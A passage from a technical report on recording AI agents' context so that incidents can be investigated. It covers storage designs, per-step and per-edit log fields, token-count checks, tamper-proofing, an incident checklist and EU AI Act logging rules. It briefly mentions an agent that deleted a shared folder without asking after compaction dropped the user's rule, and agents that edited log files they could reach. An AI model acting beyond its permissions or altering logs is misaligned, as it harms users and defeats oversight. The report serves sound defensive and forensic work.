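The simplest design is for the harness to save each request to disk as it sends it. Zechner did this by altering a network function, and Claude Code does it when an environment variable is set. An investigator can then recover the context of step 120 by opening its file, without reapplying any rules or knowing which version of the software was running.

The drawback is size, because every request repeats the conversation so far. Suppose the first request has *a* tokens and each later one adds *b*. Over *N* steps, the harness sends

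$$Na + b\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

tokens, of which only *a* + *b*(*N* − 1) are distinct. With a first request of 20,000 tokens that grows by 1,000 at each step, the totals are:

| Steps | Tokens sent in all | Distinct tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 245,000 | 29,000 | 8 |
| 40 | 1,580,000 | 59,000 | 27 |
| 160 | 15,920,000 | 179,000 | 89 |

At about four bytes per token, the 160 saved requests take up 64 MB but contain only 0.7 MB of distinct text. If the harness compacts after step 160 and the summariser writes 2,000 tokens, saving the summary, which is the one part that nobody can recompute, adds only about 1% to the distinct text.

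### Recomputing the context from events

A harness can instead save the session's events and rebuild the context from them when someone needs it. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an open-source framework for building agents, works this way. Lin (2025), in *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*, compares the process to compiling a program. The session, the agent's memory and its stored files are the source code, and the text sent to the model is a "compiled view" of them. An ordered list of small programs called processors builds that view for each call, and ADK discards it afterwards. One processor adds the instructions, for example, and another drops irrelevant session events and formats the rest for the model's interface.

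This design stores little more than the distinct text, and the processors make each change to the context explicit. When ADK compacts, it also writes the summary into the session as a new event. But Lin explains that the system can then prune the raw events that the summary covers. If an operator prunes them, an investigator can still rebuild the steps after the compaction but not those before it. ADK writes the summary in the background, so some steps may run before it is ready, and the log has to show which step first used it.

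The greater weakness is that a recomputed context is only as accurate as the code that recomputes it. OpenCode's clearing rule gave different contexts depending on a detail of one comparison, so the investigator needs the exact version and settings of every processor. They also need the code that ran, including any bugs. For example, the intended rule would have given the wrong context during the Claude Code bug of March 2026.

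### Storing each block once

The third design is as exact as saving every request, but its log is close to the size of one that saves only events. It uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The usual choice, SHA-256, gives 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. The harness splits each request into blocks, such as the system prompt, one tool definition or one message, and saves each block once under its hash. For each step, it then saves only an ordered list of hashes. Git, the version-control system, stores files on the same principle.

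In the shared-folder session from the start of this report, S stands for the hash of the system prompt, T for the tool definitions, U for the user's message requesting that the agent ask first, X1 to X9 for the exchanges, M for the summary, and Q for the instruction to write it.

| Model call | Ordered list | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step 7 | S, T, U, X1 to X6 | 15,100 |
| Summariser | U, X1 to X6, Q | 12,100 plus the instruction |
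| Step 8 | S, T, M, X7 | 5,400 |
| Step 10, the deletion | S, T, M, X7, X8, X9 | 9,400 |

In a minute or two, an investigator can see from the last row that U wasn't in the context at step 10, then open M and find that it omits the request to ask first.

The lists can take up more space than the text. Suppose the first of the 160 requests has 40 blocks and each step adds two, a reply and a tool result. The full lists would contain 31,840 hashes and take up about 2 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for the text. The harness can avoid this by saving each list as a change to an earlier one ("the first 42 entries of step 2, then these two"). That needs only 358 hashes and brings the whole record to about 0.75 MB.

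Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data* describes a log-reading tool that stores Claude Code's saved requests and replies in a similar way. The tool saves each tool definition and each string of 1 KiB or more once, then builds every later request from references to those pieces, copied stretches of earlier requests and short literal text. On two captures, the stored files took up 25.5% and 21.6% of the original size, and the tool rebuilt all 42 requests and replies exactly. This four- to fivefold reduction is far smaller than 89-fold, but the captures were short and so had little repetition to remove.

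The lists can also reveal context edits. If the list for one step contains the whole previous list plus new entries at the end, the harness only added text. If an earlier entry is missing or different, something changed the history. Comparing exact hashes gives false alarms, though, because Claude Code moves a caching marker to the newest message at each step, so an unchanged message's hash can differ at the next step. When the developers left the marker in, 6 of 10 comparisons of unchanged history failed. A harness should therefore keep one hash of the exact bytes, for proof, and another that ignores such markers, for finding edits.

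Sharing blocks makes a disk error more damaging. If an error destroys the block containing the system prompt, nobody can rebuild any of the 160 contexts, whereas losing a file of saved requests affects one step. A second copy of the blocks takes another 0.75 MB. Apache SkyWalking also limits chains of references to 32, and its tool rebuilds every request as it saves it, so a fault in the method shows up immediately rather than after an incident.

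| Design | Size in the 160-step example | What an investigator needs to rebuild one step | What one lost record affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved requests | 64 MB | One file | That step |
| Events and edits | About 0.7 MB | All earlier events, the memory files, and the exact code and settings | That step and usually every later one |
| Blocks under hashes | About 0.75 MB | The step's list and its blocks | Every step that used the block |

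Hashed blocks are the best default, but they show only that the context changed. To show why it changed, the harness also has to save a record of each edit. An operator that saves both can check one against the other by recomputing a context from the events and comparing its hash with the saved one.

### What to record at every step

Each field in the table below answers a question that came up in one of the earlier cases.

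| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, settings and beta options | Which model should an investigator replay, and how? |
| Versions of the harness and of any gateway | Which rules for editing the context were in force? |
| System prompt and tool definitions | What standing rules and tools did the model have? |
| Ordered list of contents | What did the model read, and in what order? |
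| Memory files in the context, with a hash of each version | Did the model read the note before or after someone changed it? |
| Request and response identifiers | Which of the provider's records belong to this step? |
| Edits and dropped blocks that the provider reported | What did the provider remove after the request arrived? |
| Encrypted items, exactly as received | Can the provider decrypt the context, or the operator replay it? |
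| Raw reply and the reason it ended | What did the model request, and did the call finish? |
| Input tokens: new, written to cache, read from cache | Does a rebuilt context have the right length? |

Response identifiers are easy to overlook. If the provider stores the conversation and a request contains only the new message, an investigator needs the identifier to link that request to the rest of the conversation.

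The safest place to capture the request is the last piece of software the operator controls, which may be a gateway such as LiteLLM. Frameworks such as LangChain sit between the agent and the provider, and a final conversion step can change the text after it leaves the framework. Apache SkyWalking notes that its LangChain records hold what the framework passed to the chat model, not the request the provider received.

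It also helps to record what happened to any text that the log doesn't hold in full. Apache SkyWalking's format labels each part of a message as available, truncated, redacted, omitted, unavailable or too large, and records its original size. An investigator can then tell an empty tool result from one that was removed.

Tool calls need a similar check at the receiving end. In Claude Code, a hook (a script that runs before a tool call) can rewrite the input, but the transcript keeps the model's version. If the agent asked to delete one folder and a hook changed the path, someone reading only the transcript would blame the model for the wrong deletion. Apache SkyWalking's plugin stores the size and hash of the input the tool's server received, which is enough to show that it differs from the model's version.

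### What to record for every context edit

The middle column shows what the harness would have written before step 8 of the shared-folder session.

| Field | Shared-folder session | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Next input of 17,100 tokens, over the limit of 16,000 | Why did the harness edit the context at this point? |
| Tokens before and after | 17,100 and 5,400 | How much did the model lose? |
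| Removed range | U, X1 to X6 | Which messages could the model no longer read? |
| Text kept word for word | X7 | Which messages survived unchanged? |
| Summariser and its settings | The agent's own model | Which model left the rule out? |
| Summary prompt, with any focus text | Q | Did the instructions ask for constraints? |
| Summariser's raw output | M | What did the summariser write? |
| Text the harness inserted | M | What did the agent receive? |
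| Files inserted again, with their hashes | None | Could a file have brought the rule back? |

The raw output and the inserted text are the same here, but they can differ because some harnesses shorten or filter a summary before the model gets it. If the rule is in the raw output but not in the inserted text, the summariser kept it and the harness dropped it afterwards. A reader needs both in the log to tell whether the summariser or the harness dropped the rule.

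The record should list the identifiers of the removed messages rather than their number. An investigator who reads "Removed 13 messages" has to guess whether the count included the user's message or treated a tool call and its result as one item. The same record works for truncation and clearing, with the summariser fields left empty. It should also cover edits that the provider reports, so that every edit appears in one sequence.

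### Checking a rebuild against the provider's token count

A provider's reply includes the number of input tokens it counted. The operator's software doesn't produce that number, so it is a useful check on a rebuilt context. The check needs the sum of all the input counts in the reply. In an example from Apache SkyWalking's documentation, the provider counted 2 new input tokens, 20,729 read from its cache and 19,709 written to it, so the model received 40,440 tokens.

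The check compares this total, *n*, with the count for the rebuilt context, *n̂*:

$$\delta_t = n_t - \hat{n}_t$$

A value of zero means that the lengths agree. Suppose the provider reported 9,400 tokens at step 10 of the shared-folder session, and an investigator tries four versions of the context:

| Rebuilt context at step 10 | Its length | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the log up to that step | 21,100 | −11,700 |
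| The summary and the exchanges after it | 9,400 | 0 |
| The same, with the user's first message kept | 9,500 | −100 |
| The same as the second version, with a different summary of equal length | 9,400 | 0 |

The count rules out the first version. If the counting is exact, it also rules out the third, in which the model still had the request to ask first. It can't distinguish the second version from the fourth or show that two messages are in the wrong order. Hashes of the saved blocks can do both, but of the two methods, only the count can detect text that the provider added or removed.

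The investigator has to count tokens with the provider's own method for the same model, because OpenCode's estimate of four characters per token can be off by a quarter. At this length, that is an error of more than 2,000 tokens, which would hide the 100-token message.

Even without a full rebuild, the change in the reported input token count between steps can show when an edit happened. In the shared-folder session, the count falls from 15,100 at step 7 to 5,400 at step 8. The harness added a 2,000-token exchange in between, so edits must have removed a net 11,700 tokens, which matches the removal of 12,100 tokens and the insertion of a 400-token summary. Fixed text that the investigator doesn't have, such as an unknown system prompt, doesn't affect the difference. Small edits are harder to spot, because clearing 1,500 tokens during a step that adds 2,000 still leaves the count rising.

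A mismatch can occur even when the rebuild is correct. If each of Anthropic's notices about remaining tokens takes 30 tokens, the difference δ grows by 30 with every tool call. Steady growth therefore suggests the notices are the cause, while a sudden jump suggests an edit. Hidden reasoning can also contribute to the difference. The count is reliable only for calls that finished, so an interrupted step may have no usable count.

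### Objections to keeping this much

A complete record of an agent's context contains whatever the agent read, which could include private email, medical details and other people's names. An operator may reasonably keep less, but can keep the structure for longer than the text. When Apache SkyWalking's tool deletes a conversation's content, it can leave a "skeleton" with the order of the records, their sizes, the token counts and the references between blocks. Someone who later obtains the text from another source, such as the user's own copy, can check whether it fits the skeleton. The skeleton alone would show that the user's first message dropped out of the context at step 8, but not what the message contained.

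Hashing a block doesn't anonymize it, however. If the block consists of a ten-digit phone number, anyone with the hash can hash all 10 billion possible numbers and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by using a keyed hash, which also depends on a secret key, and storing the key apart from the log.

Passwords and access keys are a more serious case of the same problem, because an attacker who steals the log could use them to get into other systems. Secrets are easier to remove from hashed blocks than from saved requests. A key that the agent read at step 20 of the 160-step session appears in 140 later requests, and the operator would have to remove it from every one. With hashed blocks, the operator deletes one block, and the lists still show that something was there, but any other text in that block is lost too. An operator who removes secrets before saving should store a placeholder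 of similar length, since a replay needs something in that position. The rest of the log is still sensitive, and few people should have access to it.

Text takes little storage. A thousand sessions a day like the 160-step example would add about 0.75 GB. Images take more, and a single pasted screenshot took up 4.6 MB in one Claude Code log. Apache SkyWalking's tool can leave out a piece that is too large and keep its hash. If the user still has the image, an investigator can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. Writing the records also takes time, but the harness can do it while it waits for the model's reply.

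A harder objection is that whoever controls the log can change it. Hashes catch accidental damage well. Apache SkyWalking ends each file with a count of its records and a hash of everything before it, and its reader rejects a file whose last line is missing or doesn't match, because a file that had been cut short would otherwise look like a shorter conversation. But a person with access to the whole log could change a message and recompute every hash. To guard against this, the harness can send each file's closing hash, soon after writing it, to a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can alter. If someone later changed the file, its hash would no longer match the stored one. The hash contains none of the text, so this doesn't add to the privacy problem.

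The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack edited the log files they could reach. Even a perfect log shows only what the operator's software sent, not any hidden text the provider added. Providers could address this by returning a hash of the full prompt with each reply, which would reveal nothing about the hidden text. The operator couldn't recompute the hash, but the provider would have committed to one version of the prompt before any dispute.

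### The first hours after an incident

Few operators keep records this complete, so the most urgent evidence after an incident is whatever the harness, the gateway and the provider happen to have. Some of it disappears within days, and careless handling can destroy more. The following order works for most agents that run on a user's machine or server:

1. Take away the agent's access by revoking its credentials and blocking its network connection. Don't resume the session, ask the agent what happened or run a manual compaction, because each of these changes the record. Killing the process may lose text that the harness hasn't yet written to disk, so do it first only if nothing else stops the harm.
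2. Turn off automatic deletion on every machine involved. The incident may have begun in an older session whose log is close to expiring.
3. Copy the harness's whole folder, with the time of each file's last change. Compute a hash of every copied file and send the list to someone outside the team.
4. Copy what entered the context from elsewhere, such as project instructions, policy documents and the agent's notes, together with any version history.
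5. Write down the versions and settings of the harness, its extensions and the gateway, the exact model identifier, and any environment variables that change the harness's behaviour.
6. Send the provider the request and response identifiers, and ask it to preserve the matching records and decryption keys.
7. Replay the decision while the model is still available, with tools that can't do damage.
8. Question the agent last, in a copy of the session.

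The third step covers more than the session file. Claude Code keeps the user's prompt history, earlier versions of files, shell snapshots, pasted text and long tool outputs in separate places. Apache SkyWalking lists these as files its own tool doesn't collect, so an operator who relies on such a tool has to copy them separately. A session's files can also be spread over several project folders, as they were in 7 of the 61 sessions Apache SkyWalking examined, including one with files in six folders. In each case, the files outside the main project folder were the scripts that started subagents, so a search of the main folder would have found the conversation but not those scripts.

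The sixth step helps little under a zero-data-retention agreement, because the operator may hold the only copy of the records. In that case the third step matters most, and deleting the folder to clean up after an incident would permanently destroy the evidence.

### What technical conventions cover

No binding rule requires most operators to keep such records, but several standards bodies are working on related standards. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names for monitoring data, so that one vendor's tools can read another's records. Its conventions for generative AI cover each call to a model. The database company Greptime (2026) described version 1.37 of these conventions as the turning point for chat history. Earlier versions recorded each message as a separate event, which proved hard to search. Since 1.37, a harness can attach the system instructions, input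 messages and output messages to each call as three fields. Version 1.38 added tool definitions, and 1.40 added the cache token counts that the check above needs.

A harness that fills in all of these fields is using the saved-requests design and has the same size problem. TrueFoundry points out that the event carrying the chat history is opt-in, so few users will have the content by default. The captured messages also follow OpenTelemetry's own structure, so they aren't a byte-for-byte copy of the request.

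The changes that Greptime lists for versions 1.37 to 1.39 don't include a field for context edits. An investigator could infer a compaction from a message list that suddenly got shorter, but couldn't tell what triggered it or which model wrote the summary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the conventions' status as "Development", and the project has since moved them to a separate repository, so a later version could add a field for context edits.

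### What the EU AI Act and the draft standards require

The European Union has the most specific legal duty to keep logs of AI systems. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The article doesn't mention prompts, summaries or context edits. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

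Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep these logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum, according to BAUER GROUP's compliance notes on the Act, *Record-Keeping*. Claude Code's 30-day default would be too short for a high-risk system built on it.

None of this applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The duty would probably cover an agent that screens job applications, but probably not one that tidies a personal inbox or writes code. Most of the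 incidents in this report would therefore fall outside it.

Two draft standards will fill in some of the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they divide the work. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes how to log AI systems in general, and the European prEN 18229-1 links that work to the AI Act. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

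The draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2025) lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, drift in the model's behaviour and human interventions. Context edits aren't on the list, but the draft names communication between an AI system and its components as a possible source of log data, and a summariser is such a component. The draft also bases the choice of events on a risk assessment. A company that knew about the inbox experiment would find it hard to argue that compaction poses no risk when an agent has a delete tool.

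CEN's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, comes closer to the requirement set out here. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from the automatic logs, "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This requires less than recording the exact text of each context, but a log without any trace of compaction might not meet it. For example, if compaction removed a recruitment agent's instruction to ignore applicants' ages, a log that still showed the instruction would wrongly suggest that the agent was working within its intended purpose.

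The draft defines an event broadly enough to include a context edit, since the definition covers changes to the data the system is processing. But its examples are sensor readings, accuracy and security status, and its headings for events to log don't mention context edits. The clauses under those headings may still require logging them, and so may the provider's own assessment, because the provider decides how much traceability the system's purpose calls for. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must also keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and find its cause. The draft counts damage to health and fundamental rights as harm, but it counts damage to property only if that can lead to one of these, so a deleted inbox alone wouldn't qualify.

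*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions aren't enough even for the Act's own purposes. It traces many serious failures to breakdowns between people and AI systems, such as unclear delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and proposes a minimum record of those interactions. A lost request for approval is one such breakdown. The record would show that the user made the request, but an investigator would still need the effective context to find out whether the model had the request when it acted.
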